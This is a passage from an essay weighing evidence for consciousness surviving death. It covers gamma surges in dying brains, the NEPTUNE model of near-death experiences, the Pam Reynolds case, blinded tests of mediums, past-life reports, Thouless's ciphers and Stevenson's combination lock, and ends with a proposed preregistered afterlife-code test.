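Muscles in the scalp, face and neck also produce fast electrical signals, which electrodes on the head can pick up. Shaw and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers temporarily paralysed two volunteers, and the gamma power recorded from their scalps fell by a factor of 10 to 200. Xu's team looked for muscle signals in their two patients. They found none in one patient and traced part of the other's surge to muscles near the temples. Removing that part reduced the surge but did not eliminate it, and the increase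 in connections was unchanged.

Seizures are harder to rule out. Both patients with a surge had a history of seizures, and the two without a surge did not. A specialist found no seizure on the EEGs from their last hours, but Xu and colleagues accept that scalp electrodes could have missed a small one deep in the brain. They also accept that the surge might be a side effect of dying, unrelated to experience.

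Even if the surges came entirely from the brain, they wouldn't show that the patients experienced anything, and none of the patients survived to report an experience. Gamma waves are a much less reliable sign of consciousness than the perturbational complexity index. The rats were under anaesthesia during their surges, and Borjigin's team had found little difference in the same rats' absolute gamma power between waking and anaesthesia. Synchronised activity can also occur without awareness, as in a generalised seizure.

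EEG studies of DMT, a drug that can produce experiences very like near-death ones, give mixed evidence. The first studies mainly found stronger slow waves, while some later ones also found more gamma activity. In 2024 Martial's team recorded the EEGs of healthy volunteers who fainted in the laboratory. Those who described something like a near-death experience had stronger slow waves, especially in areas involved in awareness of one's own body. The volunteers had not had a cardiac arrest, but unlike the dying patients, they woke up and could describe what they had experienced.

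The surge of brain activity in the rats also ended within about half a minute of the heart stopping, so it couldn't explain three minutes of awareness in the AWARE patient, even if it explained some other people's experiences.

### The NEPTUNE model

Martial and colleagues combine many earlier explanations in a model called NEPTUNE (the Neurophysiological Evolutionary Psychological Theory Understanding Near-death Experience). In a cardiac arrest, it works roughly as follows:

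1. Blood pressure and oxygen fall, carbon dioxide builds up and the brain becomes more acidic.
2. Neurons run short of energy and can no longer control their electric charge, so for a time they fire more easily.
3. They release large amounts of the chemicals that carry signals between them, and also fail to clear these away.
4. Those chemicals produce the various features of the experience, especially in people who are prone to detachment or to having elements of REM sleep intrude while they are awake.

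| Feature | Proposed cause |
|---|---|
| Deep peace | Serotonin acting on calming receptors, with endorphins and GABA |
| Vivid visions | Serotonin acting on the receptors that psychedelics stimulate, with dopamine |
| A sense of being more real than everyday life | Dopamine |
| Detachment from oneself | Possibly glutamate |
| A lasting memory | Noradrenaline, acetylcholine and glutamate |

The evolutionary part of the model compares near-death experiences to the way some animals play dead when they can neither fight nor escape. Calm and stillness might have helped our ancestors survive an attack, and the visions might have been a by-product.

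Some of the evidence for the model is quite good. In suffocating rats, serotonin in the brain rose to 100 or 200 times its normal level. In a placebo-controlled study, volunteers who took DMT described much the same things as people who had been near death. But nobody has measured these chemicals in a person during a near-death experience. Martial and colleagues call the model theoretical and say they don't know which of the processes are necessary or sufficient.

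The model also depends on neurons that can still signal to one another, so serotonin can't be expected to have the same effect in a silent cortex as DMT has in a healthy one. NEPTUNE could therefore explain experiences in the seconds before the EEG goes flat, during effective chest compressions or during recovery, but not an experience during complete electrical silence.

### Greyson and Pehlivanova's critique

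Greyson and his colleague Marieta Pehlivanova at the University of Virginia published a detailed critique of NEPTUNE. UVA Health's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say* summarises their main objections:

- Neurological hallucinations usually involve only one sense, whereas people near death may see, hear, smell and touch.
- Hallucinations soon fade from memory, but people remember near-death experiences vividly for decades.
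- Electrical stimulation of the brain has never produced a real out-of-body experience, let alone accurate perception of something the person's eyes could not see.

The first two objections are fairly weak. Dreams and psychedelic experiences often involve several senses, and many people remember a psychedelic experience for years. Near-death experiences should be compared with these rather than with the voices or flashes that a small brain lesion might cause.

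The third is stronger, because the stimulation studies that Martial's team cite produced only parts of the experience, such as a feeling of leaving the body or of someone standing nearby. However, in 2002 Olaf Blanke and colleagues stimulated the right side of an epilepsy patient's brain, and she reported seeing herself lying in bed from above, though only her legs and lower trunk. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Nautilus' *The Afterlife Is in Our Heads*, says that the brain generates our sense of where we are, and that this sense can change when the brain is in a particular state. That would explain why people feel they are on the ceiling, but not how they could see accurately from there, so the dispute depends on whether anyone really has.

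Martial's team excluded dualism from their review because they thought no neuroscientific evidence supported it. They have replied to other critics, though apparently not to Greyson and Pehlivanova. In one reply, *Reply to ‘Perils and pitfalls of near-death experience research’*, Martial (2025) places dualistic theories in domains such as religion and philosophy. This dismisses their relevance to neuroscience too quickly. If several patients had named the hidden pictures, neuroscientists would have had a result to explain that no theory about serotonin would account for.

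Greyson and Pehlivanova are right that NEPTUNE, a theory of how the brain produces near-death experiences, leaves a lot unexplained. But gaps in the theory aren't evidence that something other than the brain produces these experiences, just as the hard problem of consciousness isn't evidence for souls.

### The Pam Reynolds case

In August 1991 the singer Pam Reynolds had an operation in Phoenix, Arizona, to remove a large aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) at the base of her brain. It could have burst during surgery, so Robert Spetzler's team cooled her body, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her head. Her eyes were taped shut, and moulded earphones played loud clicks so the team could check whether her brainstem was responding.

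Reynolds later described leaving her body, watching the operation and meeting dead relatives in a bright light. Her case is famous because few people have been monitored so closely while they had so little brain activity. The cardiologist Michael Sabom interviewed her about three years later and matched her account to the hospital's records in his book *Light and Death* (1998).

| Approximate time | What the doctors did | What Reynolds described |
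|---|---|---|
| 7:15 a.m. | Brought her in and anaesthetised her | Losing track of time |
| 8:40 | Started to open her skull with a small saw; a heart surgeon looked for a suitable artery in her groin | Hearing the saw, leaving her body and seeing the saw; a woman saying her vessels were too small |
| 10:50 | Began to cool her blood through a bypass machine | Nothing that fixes a time |
| 11:05 | Stopped her heart; the EEG went flat | Nothing that fixes a time |
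| 11:25 | Drained her blood at about 16°C, when her brainstem no longer responded to the clicks | Nothing that fixes a time |
| Just before 12:00 | Warmed her blood again; brain activity began to return | Nothing that fixes a time |
| 12:00 | Restarted her heart with two shocks | Possibly her return to her body |
| 12:32 p.m. onwards | Turned off the bypass machine and finished the operation | Hearing "Hotel California" |
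| 2:10 | Took her to the recovery room | |

Every event in her account that anyone could check happened before or after the period when her brain was silent. She heard the saw more than two hours before her heart stopped. The conversation about her blood vessels also took place before the cooling, when her brain was warm and had a normal blood supply. The song played after her circulation had returned.

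She may have met her relatives during that silence. Her report that the experience was continuous does not establish that it lasted through the whole period, though believers often infer this. Someone can dream twice in a night and remember one long dream, and a person under anaesthetic for hours would not necessarily notice a gap.

This doesn't explain how an anaesthetised woman with taped eyes and blocked ears knew about the saw and the conversation. The anaesthetist Gerald Woerlee thinks she was briefly aware and heard them. Some patients do become aware under anaesthesia, and sound can reach the inner ear through the skull, particularly the sound of a saw cutting into it. Her defenders answer that the clicks should have drowned out speech and that the monitors showed no sign of waking.

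Reynolds compared the saw to an electric toothbrush and said that its spare blades were in something like a socket-wrench case. Both details were broadly right, though she misplaced a groove on the saw. The noise might have made her think of a dentist's drill, which looks similar to the saw, and she had three years to learn more about her operation before Sabom interviewed her. Her description is still hard to explain completely. But even if she perceived the saw without using her eyes, her brain was working at the time.

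Operations like hers could provide a much better test than emergencies, because doctors know in advance when brain activity will stop and can set up pictures and sounds before then. In 2021 Mauduit and colleagues reported no near-death experiences among 101 patients who had surgery on the aorta, many of whom had their circulation stopped. Anaesthetics may have prevented memories from forming, a problem for any study of this kind. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, a 2025 study, examined whether it was feasible to look for awareness during such operations.

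### When the experiences happen

Nobody has shown when near-death experiences happen. They could happen in the few seconds before the patient blacks out, during chest compressions or as the brain recovers. An experience that seems long could be brief, since people sometimes dream through what seems like a whole day during a short nap.

Martial's team consider recovery a promising candidate, partly because Schramm and colleagues, recording from inside single neurons in rats, found no fast gamma activity during resuscitation and saw brain function return slowly. Van Lommel and others reply that recovering patients are confused, whereas near-death experiences feel exceptionally clear. But an experience can feel clear even when the person isn't thinking clearly. Dreamers, for example, are often certain they have understood something profound, but find after waking that it doesn't make sense.

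The case of the AWARE patient who heard the defibrillator is among the best evidence of when these experiences happen, because the machine's automated voice would have played only during his resuscitation. His case makes it likely that some people are aware during a cardiac arrest, but it does not show when people who remember only tunnels and lights had those experiences.

### Whether the brain was inactive

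No study has matched a near-death experience of known timing to a recording showing that the person's brain was inactive at that time. Most patients have no EEG, so researchers infer that the brain was inactive from how quickly its activity normally stops after the heart does. That inference is reliable for the first minutes of an untreated arrest, but much less so once chest compressions begin. The AWARE patient heard the voice during compressions or shortly before them.

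Even a flat EEG does not prove that the brain is inactive, because electrodes on the scalp mainly detect large groups of cells near the surface. This limitation doesn't show that there was hidden activity complex enough for a life review. A defender of the dependence thesis who assumes such activity in every case, without evidence, is also protecting a theory with an auxiliary assumption. But anyone arguing for survival needs to show that the brain could not have supported the experience, and nobody has yet done so.

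### Whether anyone perceived without the senses

A famous example comes from a nurse who spoke to van Lommel's team. The nurse had removed a comatose man's dentures during his resuscitation and put them in a trolley drawer. About a week later, the man recognised the nurse and said where the dentures were. He said he had watched from above.

If the patient saw the drawer from the ceiling, that would be strong evidence against physicalism. But a machine was compressing his chest at the time and nobody recorded his brain activity, so it is only an assumption that his brain was not working. He could have felt someone take out his dentures, heard the drawer and later recognised the nurse's voice. The researchers also heard the account from the nurse, after the event, and were never able to question the patient.

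Hidden pictures remove most of these problems, because nobody in the room needs to know what they show and the patient can't hear or feel them. A few correct descriptions from patients with flat EEGs would be far stronger evidence than hundreds of stories about dentures and surgical saws. So far no patient has given one, although the studies have tested very few people who say they looked down from the ceiling.

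## Reported contact with the dead and tests for it

Researchers can ask a patient about a hidden picture only if the patient recovers. The philosopher Moritz Schlick still thought in 1936 that survival after death was a testable claim. He could imagine watching his own body's funeral, and said that anyone could check the claim by waiting until they died.

In 1960 John Hick compared life to a road on which one traveller expects to reach a Celestial City and another expects nothing. Neither can prove their case on the way, but if the city is there, both would see it when they turn the last corner. If death is oblivion, nobody would be left to find that out. The living need indirect evidence, and the most direct kind is an apparent message from someone who has died.

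### Readings by mediums

Mediums claim to receive messages from the dead. In an ordinary sitting, a medium can pick up clues from the client's age, clothes and reactions, and a grieving client may find meaning in vague remarks.

In 2007 Julie Beischel and Gary Schwartz tried to remove these clues. Eight mediums each gave two readings by telephone to an experimenter who knew only the first names of the dead. The readings were meant for eight bereaved students, who did not listen in. Each student later compared a reading meant for them with one meant for somebody else, without knowing which was which. They picked their own reading 13 times out of 16, which would happen by luck about once in a hundred such experiments.

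Two later studies also found more correct choices than expected. Emily Williams Kelly and Dianne Arcangel published one in 2011 after an earlier attempt failed, and Beischel's own group published the other in 2015.

| Study | Mediums | Readings to choose from | Correct choices | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beischel and Schwartz, 2007 | 8 | 2 | 13 of 16 (81%) | 50% |
| Kelly and Arcangel, 2011 | 9 | 6 | 14 of 38 (37%) | 17% |
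| Beischel and colleagues, 2015 | 20 | 2 | 38 of 58 (66%) | 50% |

Other tests of mediums have found no effect. In 2005 Ciarán O'Keeffe and Richard Wiseman had five professional mediums give readings for five people they could not see. These people did not rate the readings meant for them any higher than the others. However, a 2021 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found an average success rate equivalent to choosing correctly between two readings about 68% of the time. That average could be too high if researchers were less likely to publish failures.

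The mediums may also have had some clues. In the 2007 study, each pair of readings was for one student's dead parent and another's dead friend, so a medium could have guessed the person's generation from the first name. Someone named Barbara, for example, is probably older than someone named Brittany. Kelly and Arcangel's mediums had photographs, which reveal much more than names.

The results are interesting, but the effect is small enough that modest information leaks or selective publication could explain it. Even if a perfectly blinded test succeeded, it would not establish where the information came from, because a medium who could read minds might get it from the bereaved student, who knows what their mother was like, rather than from the mother.

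### Children who describe past lives

Some young children say they used to be someone else. They usually start at two or three and stop by about seven. The psychiatrist Ian Stevenson began investigating such cases in the 1960s and founded a unit at the University of Virginia, where Jim Tucker continued his work. The unit has collected more than 2,500 cases.

The investigators interview the child, the parents and other witnesses, and list what the child has said. They then visit the dead person's family to check each statement. But the two families have usually met before the investigators arrive, so the parents may unintentionally credit the child with things they learned from the other family. Interpreters can cause errors too. The Secular Frontier's *Survival Researcher or Christian Apologist?* quotes Stephen Braude, a philosopher sympathetic to survival, as worrying that interpreters'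 biases might affect the testimony.

A written list made before anyone has identified the dead person avoids much of this problem. In 2005 Jürgen Keil and Tucker counted only 33 cases with such a list, or a little over 1% of the collection. In one, a six-year-old Turkish boy described living in a large house by the water in Istanbul, hundreds of miles from his home. Keil later found that a man who seemed to match the boy's description had died there about fifty years earlier.

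Sybo Schouten and Stevenson compared 21 cases recorded in advance with 82 recorded afterwards, all from India and Sri Lanka. The children's statements were 77% and 78% accurate, respectively, which is some evidence that families don't greatly improve the stories later. But accuracy means little unless we know how many dead people would have fitted equally well. If a child mentions two brothers, a well and a fever, those details could fit thousands of people, and the investigators stop looking when they find one match.

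An early record also can't show where the child got the information. James Leininger, a boy from Louisiana, had nightmares about a plane crash and said he had flown a Corsair from a ship called *Natoma*. His parents eventually connected him with James Huston, a pilot from the carrier *Natoma Bay* who died in 1945. Tucker considers it a strong case because some of the documents predate the identification. However, the philosopher Michael Sudduth pointed out in 2021 that the boy had visited an air museum with a Corsair before the nightmares began. (Huston had flown Corsairs, but he died in a different type of plane.)

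### Thouless's ciphers

A medium's message can be checked only if somebody knows the answer or can find it in a document, and a psychic might have got it from the same person or document. The Cambridge psychologist Robert Thouless, who complained in *The Experimental Study of Survival* that the evidence was still mainly observational, devised a test to avoid this problem. In 1948 he published messages in cipher and kept the keys in his head, planning to send the keys through a medium after his death.

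Anyone could try a proposed key on Thouless's cipher, and only the right one would produce sensible English. A wrong guess revealed nothing about the message, so people could make any number of attempts. Earlier experimenters had left messages in sealed envelopes, but somebody had to open the envelope to check a guess, which ended the test. Thouless also invited mediums to try while he was alive. If they failed then and succeeded after his death, it would be less likely that they had read his mind.

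Bean's *The Use of Project Gutenberg and Hexagram Statistics to Help Solve Famous Unsolved Ciphers* describes the three ciphers and how people broke them.

| Cipher | Key | Who broke it | Hidden message |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Surprise" | A cipher expert, soon after publication | A line from *Macbeth* |
| Second | Francis Thompson's poem "The Hound of Heaven" | Richard Bean, by computer | That successful experiments of this kind would be strong evidence for survival |
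| Third, a replacement for the first | "Black" and "beauty" | James Gillogly and Larry Harnisch, by computer | That nobody would read it unless Thouless gave the key words |

The first and third ciphers used a five-by-five grid filled with the keyword and then the unused letters of the alphabet. Thouless replaced each pair of letters with the pair at the opposite corners of the rectangle they formed. For the third cipher, he did this twice, with a different grid each time.

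The second cipher used each word of a text to disguise one letter. Thouless illustrated the method with "To be or not to be". T is the 20th letter and O the 15th, which add up to 35. Subtracting 26, the length of the alphabet, leaves 9, so the first letter of the message moves nine places and an A becomes a J. The next word determines how far the second letter moves.

Thouless died in 1984. The Survival Research Foundation in Miami offered $1,000 to anyone who solved the code within three years, and nobody did. The Los Angeles Times' *UMGTN CMGVP TLGE RVGB* reports that about 260 attempts, many by mediums, had failed by 1995. That year Gillogly's laptop searched a dictionary and found "black" and "beauty" in four hours. Bean's program later compared the second cipher with some 31,000 books over about five days before it reached the right poem.

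In the eleven years after Thouless's death, no medium produced the two English words that would have solved the third cipher. Those failures still count, even though computers later ended the test.

### Stevenson's combination lock

Stevenson admired Thouless's idea but thought enciphering would put most people off. Stevenson (1968), in *The Combination Lock Test for Survival*, proposed a padlock instead. The owner sets a secret combination and tries to communicate it after death. The lock he chose takes three numbers, each from a dial of fifty, so the chance of opening it with one random guess is

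1 / (50 × 50 × 50) = 1 in 125,000

Because six digits might be hard to remember after dying, Stevenson suggested deriving them from a word or phrase. A becomes 1, B becomes 2 and so on to I, J becomes 0, and the count starts again at K. The first six letters of "Communicate" would give 35-33-14. Thouless and the parapsychologist J. G. Pratt thought it would be safer to pick random numbers first and find a phrase to fit them, since friends might guess a favourite phrase, but Stevenson was more worried about forgetting the phrase.

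He got the idea from Helen Greaves, an English psychic whose husband had died without telling her the combination of his document box. After many failed attempts, she felt that he was guiding her hand, and the box opened. This is weak evidence because her husband had often opened the box in front of her, and although he tried to hide the numbers, she may have noticed more than she realised.

A lock makes mind-reading a less likely explanation because no living person knows the combination. Somebody with clairvoyance, the supposed power to perceive hidden things directly, would have to see the mechanism and then work out the numbers. Stevenson compared this to someone with no musical training writing out a tune from the holes in a player-piano roll. He wanted mediums to try the locks while the owners were still alive, to find out whether anyone could open them. Pratt raised the possibility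 that a psychic might look into the past and see the owner's notes, so Stevenson advised people not to write anything down.

Stevenson set his own lock in the late 1960s. According to Futility Closet's *Late Word* (2018), he said of the word he chose, "if I remember anything on the other side, I shall surely remember it." He died in 2007, and The Japan Times reported in January 2025 that the lock was still closed.

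### A long run of failures

Augustine's *How Not To Do Survival Research* (2022) lists 17 dead people who took part in tests of this general kind, beginning with Frederic Myers, a founder of the Society for Psychical Research, who died in 1901. The physicist Oliver Lodge left a sequence of piano notes. After Charles Fryer died in 2005, 35 psychics tried to describe a poem he had recorded on tape, and none came close. The University of Virginia has about two dozen locks for such tests. Augustine knows of no solutions except by codebreakers and obvious frauds, although he mentions a few reported successes, including that of Greaves, which he considers dubious.

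It is hard to say how much these failures count against survival. About 1,000 people registered with a website for such codes, but nobody seems to know how many have died or how often mediums have tried to contact them. Some tests were also poor, such as Harry Houdini's, because his widow already knew the code.

Beischel doesn't ask mediums for combinations because, she says, they don't usually report this type of information. That is a reasonable way to design an experiment, but as Augustine points out, it doesn't explain why they can't report it. Mediums say the dead pass on pet names and memories of holidays, so one would think the dead might occasionally pass on a single meaningful word.

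### What survival predicts

Sudduth thinks such arguments, from either side, rest on guesses about the dead. His reasoning goes like this:

1. Survival predicts messages only with auxiliary assumptions about what the dead remember, want and can do.
2. We need some reason to accept these assumptions other than the messages themselves.
3. Nobody has one.
4. So we don't know how probable the messages are if survival is true, and can't say that they favour it over a rival.

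Sudduth (2014) finds that the case for survival based on mediums needs about eight assumptions, including that the dead are conscious without a body, keep detailed memories and know what is happening among the living. A further assumption is needed to explain why they so often get basic facts about themselves wrong, which might be that communicating weakens their minds or that the medium garbles what they say.

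The philosopher C. J. Ducasse compared mediums to a telephone. Suppose a friend's plane crashes, and months later a stranger calls to say that the friend survived but can't come to the phone. If the stranger knew enough private details, we would believe the stranger. Sudduth (2014), in *Getting Sober about Survival (Part 3 of 3)*, replies that we would do so partly because we already know that people sometimes survive plane crashes and usually contact their families, and that we know nothing comparable about the dead.

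The parapsychologist Gertrude Schmeidler suggested testing mediums using what people said, while alive, about making contact after death. If the dead do communicate through mediums, mediums should do better with a woman who promised to get in touch than with one who swore she never would. Sudduth objects that dying might change what people want, since much smaller events do.

Stevenson's lock shows how much depends on the assumptions. For the combination to get through, suppose that he must remember it, want to send it and be able to reach a medium, and that the medium must pass it on correctly. Suppose also that mediums make 100 different guesses, which gives them a 0.08% chance of opening the lock by luck. If the four conditions are independent and equally likely, the likelihood ratios for survival against oblivion are:

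| Chance that each condition holds | Chance that the combination gets through | Ratio if the lock opens | Ratio if it stays shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 820 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 6% | 79 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.1 | 0.9999 |

Under the most generous assumptions, opening the lock would be very strong evidence for survival, and failing to open it would reduce the odds of survival by about two-thirds. Under the least generous assumptions, neither result would matter. A believer can choose any row, but it isn't fair to change rows depending on the result, using the top one when a medium succeeds and the bottom one when the lock stays shut.

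Sudduth's demand for independent support seems too strict for a prediction this exact. If a medium opened the lock on the first try, survival and its four assumptions, taken together, would become far more probable relative to luck, even though nobody had tested the assumptions separately. Some of the assumptions are also almost part of what people hope for, since few would want to survive without their memories and attachments. The ability to reach a medium is not part of that hope, and it has the least support of the four.

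### Psychic powers of the living

Survival has rival explanations besides luck and fraud. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Postmortem Survival*, Braude divides them into "Usual Suspects", such as misreporting and forgotten memories, and "Unusual Suspects", such as exceptional memory or talents that emerge only in a trance. Braude also takes seriously the idea that mediums have psychic powers and use them, perhaps unknowingly, on the living. This explanation has the advantage that nobody doubts that mediums exist. Sudduth (2013), in *A Critical Response to David Lund's Argument for Postmortem Survival*, considers it the nearest rival to survival.

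The best-known test case is Leonora Piper, a Boston medium of the 1890s. In her trances she often spoke or wrote as "G. P.", supposedly George Pellew, a young writer who had recently died. *Not So Fast* (Braude, Barušs and colleagues, 2022) reports that G. P. met 150 sitters, 30 of whom had known Pellew, and recognised 29 of the 30. The exception was a woman who had been a girl when Pellew last saw her.

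If Piper was reading her sitters' minds, she should have recognised the young woman too, so this one failure fits survival rather well. But Piper had earlier spoken for a "Dr Phinuit", supposedly a French physician, who knew hardly any French and whom nobody could trace. If her mind could invent Phinuit, it could perhaps have constructed G. P. from information she had picked up by psychic or ordinary means. Augustine suspects she heard gossip, but Braude and his co-authors answer that he gives no evidence that gossip reached her about these particular sitters, many of whom were anonymous.

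Defenders of survival often say that the psychic explanation requires absurdly strong powers. Sudduth replies that survival requires them too. Without eyes, Pellew would have needed something like clairvoyance to recognise his friends, and without a body, he would have had to move Piper's hand directly. Edward Kelly disagrees in a review of Sudduth's book, *A Philosophical Critique of Empirical Arguments for Postmortem Survival* (2016). Pellew would already have had his own memories, whereas Piper would have had to collect them from many people and assemble them into a convincing portrayal of him. This is an advantage for the survival explanation, if the reports are accurate.

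C. D. Broad saw that psychic powers would weaken the case for survival by offering another explanation of the messages. But they would also strengthen it, because they would mean that minds can do things no known brain process explains, and we would then have less reason to be sure that minds can't exist without brains. It isn't clear how much less, because telepathy between two living people might still need two working brains.

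The failed tests also count against these powers. While she was alive, Susy Smith, who ran the website for codes, challenged psychics to find her key, and none did. If people could read minds well enough to account for G. P., someone should have found it.

### The Bigelow contest

In 2021 the businessman Robert Bigelow offered prizes of up to $500,000 for essays on the best evidence that consciousness survives permanent bodily death. Six judges chose 29 winners from 204 entries. The organisers asked for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", and several winners claimed to have provided it.

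In his paper, Augustine objects that eight of the winning essays relied heavily on eyewitness testimony, ignored the long record of failed tests and tried to explain away the evidence that minds depend on brains. He also thinks Bigelow should have commissioned a review by independent scientists. One winning essay, by Arnaud Delorme, Dean Radin and Helané Wahbeh, surveyed 422 American academics about which experiments would persuade them most. The most popular choice was a controlled test of whether people see accurately from outside their bodies during a near-death experience. Augustine points out that researchers had already tried this without success.

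Braude replied with four co-authors, including Delorme, Radin and Wahbeh. They shared some of Augustine's doubts about the judging and the legal standard, but thought he had passed over the best cases. They also offered several reasons why the tests might fail even if people do survive:

- Psychic abilities may be rare, and laboratory conditions may suppress them.
- People in telepathy experiments are often distracted from the official target by something more interesting, and a lock is not very interesting.
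- The dead may not care about the test.

They concluded that failures would "at best only disconfirm a particular model of personal survival".

That is true, and it is close to Sudduth's own argument. But if we know so little about the dead that we can learn almost nothing from their silence, we also can't be confident that they would produce the messages in the successful cases. Braude and his co-authors do accept that believers can't just say that test conditions might have interfered, but must give reasons to think that they did.

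In his 2024 assessment, Sudduth, a friend of both men, mostly sided with Augustine. He thought the reply often missed Augustine's actual arguments and never made clear its claim about survival or its standard of evidence. He also rejected the courtroom standard, because courts have rules on hearsay and nobody had cross-examined the witnesses in the essays, as a court would.

Michael Sudduth found a common mistake in how believers rule out chance. The Secular Frontier's *(Part 2) Michael Sudduth on The Augustine-Braude Bigelow Survival Debate* quotes his example of a roulette wheel in Monte Carlo that came up black 26 times in a row in 1913. The odds against this on a fair wheel were about 137 million to one, but it doesn't follow that the wheel was probably crooked. We would also need to know how likely the run was on a crooked wheel, and how common crooked wheels were. Similarly, if a medium's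 hits would be a billion-to-one fluke, we would still need to know how likely they would be if the medium were in contact with the dead.

### A test that could move both sides

Braude and his co-authors complained that Augustine never said whether a success would change his mind. The Secular Frontier's *When Will Survival Researchers Move Past Defending the Indefensible?* (2022) quotes his later, partial answer that he would be keen to see replications if a medium got even one afterlife code right in dozens of properly checked attempts. The same issue of the Journal of Scientific Exploration contains a proposal for preregistered tests, in which researchers publish their methods and predictions beforehand. Augustine wrote it with Etienne LeBel and Adam Rock, who had worked with Beischel on her blinded readings.

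A good test could combine Thouless's unlimited guesses with Stevenson's simplicity, and use a code that computers can't break:

1. Several hundred volunteers each use dice to pick six words from a list of 7,776, which allows about 2 × 10²³ combinations. They memorise the words and write nothing down.
2. An offline computer turns the words into a long number from which nobody can feasibly recover them. The organisers publish the number and destroy the computer. Anyone can then check a guess, but nobody can look up the answer.
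3. Volunteers prove every year that they still know their words. Those who forget leave the study.
4. Mediums try to get the words of living and dead volunteers without knowing who is dead. If they succeed only with the dead, mind-reading among the living becomes a much less likely explanation.
5. Magicians and cryptographers chosen by both sides look for ways to cheat.
6. Before the test starts, believers state what share of the dead they expect to get through, and sceptics state how many successes would change their minds.

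Mediums who find random words too dull could agree in advance on a different target, such as a vivid scene that each volunteer has studied. Blinded judges would then compare the medium's description with the correct scene and nine others.

A single correct set of six words would practically rule out luck, and repeated successes in independent laboratories would make fraud hard to believe. A determined sceptic about survival could still argue, as Pratt might have, that the medium had looked into the past and seen the dice fall, but accepting that explanation would already mean giving up much of the usual picture of minds and brains.

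Failure would matter too, provided that believers had committed themselves to a number. If they had predicted that one dead volunteer in twenty would get through, the chance of hearing from none of the first hundred would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

If they had predicted only one in a thousand, it would be about 0.90, and the test would need thousands of dead volunteers before their silence was strong evidence.
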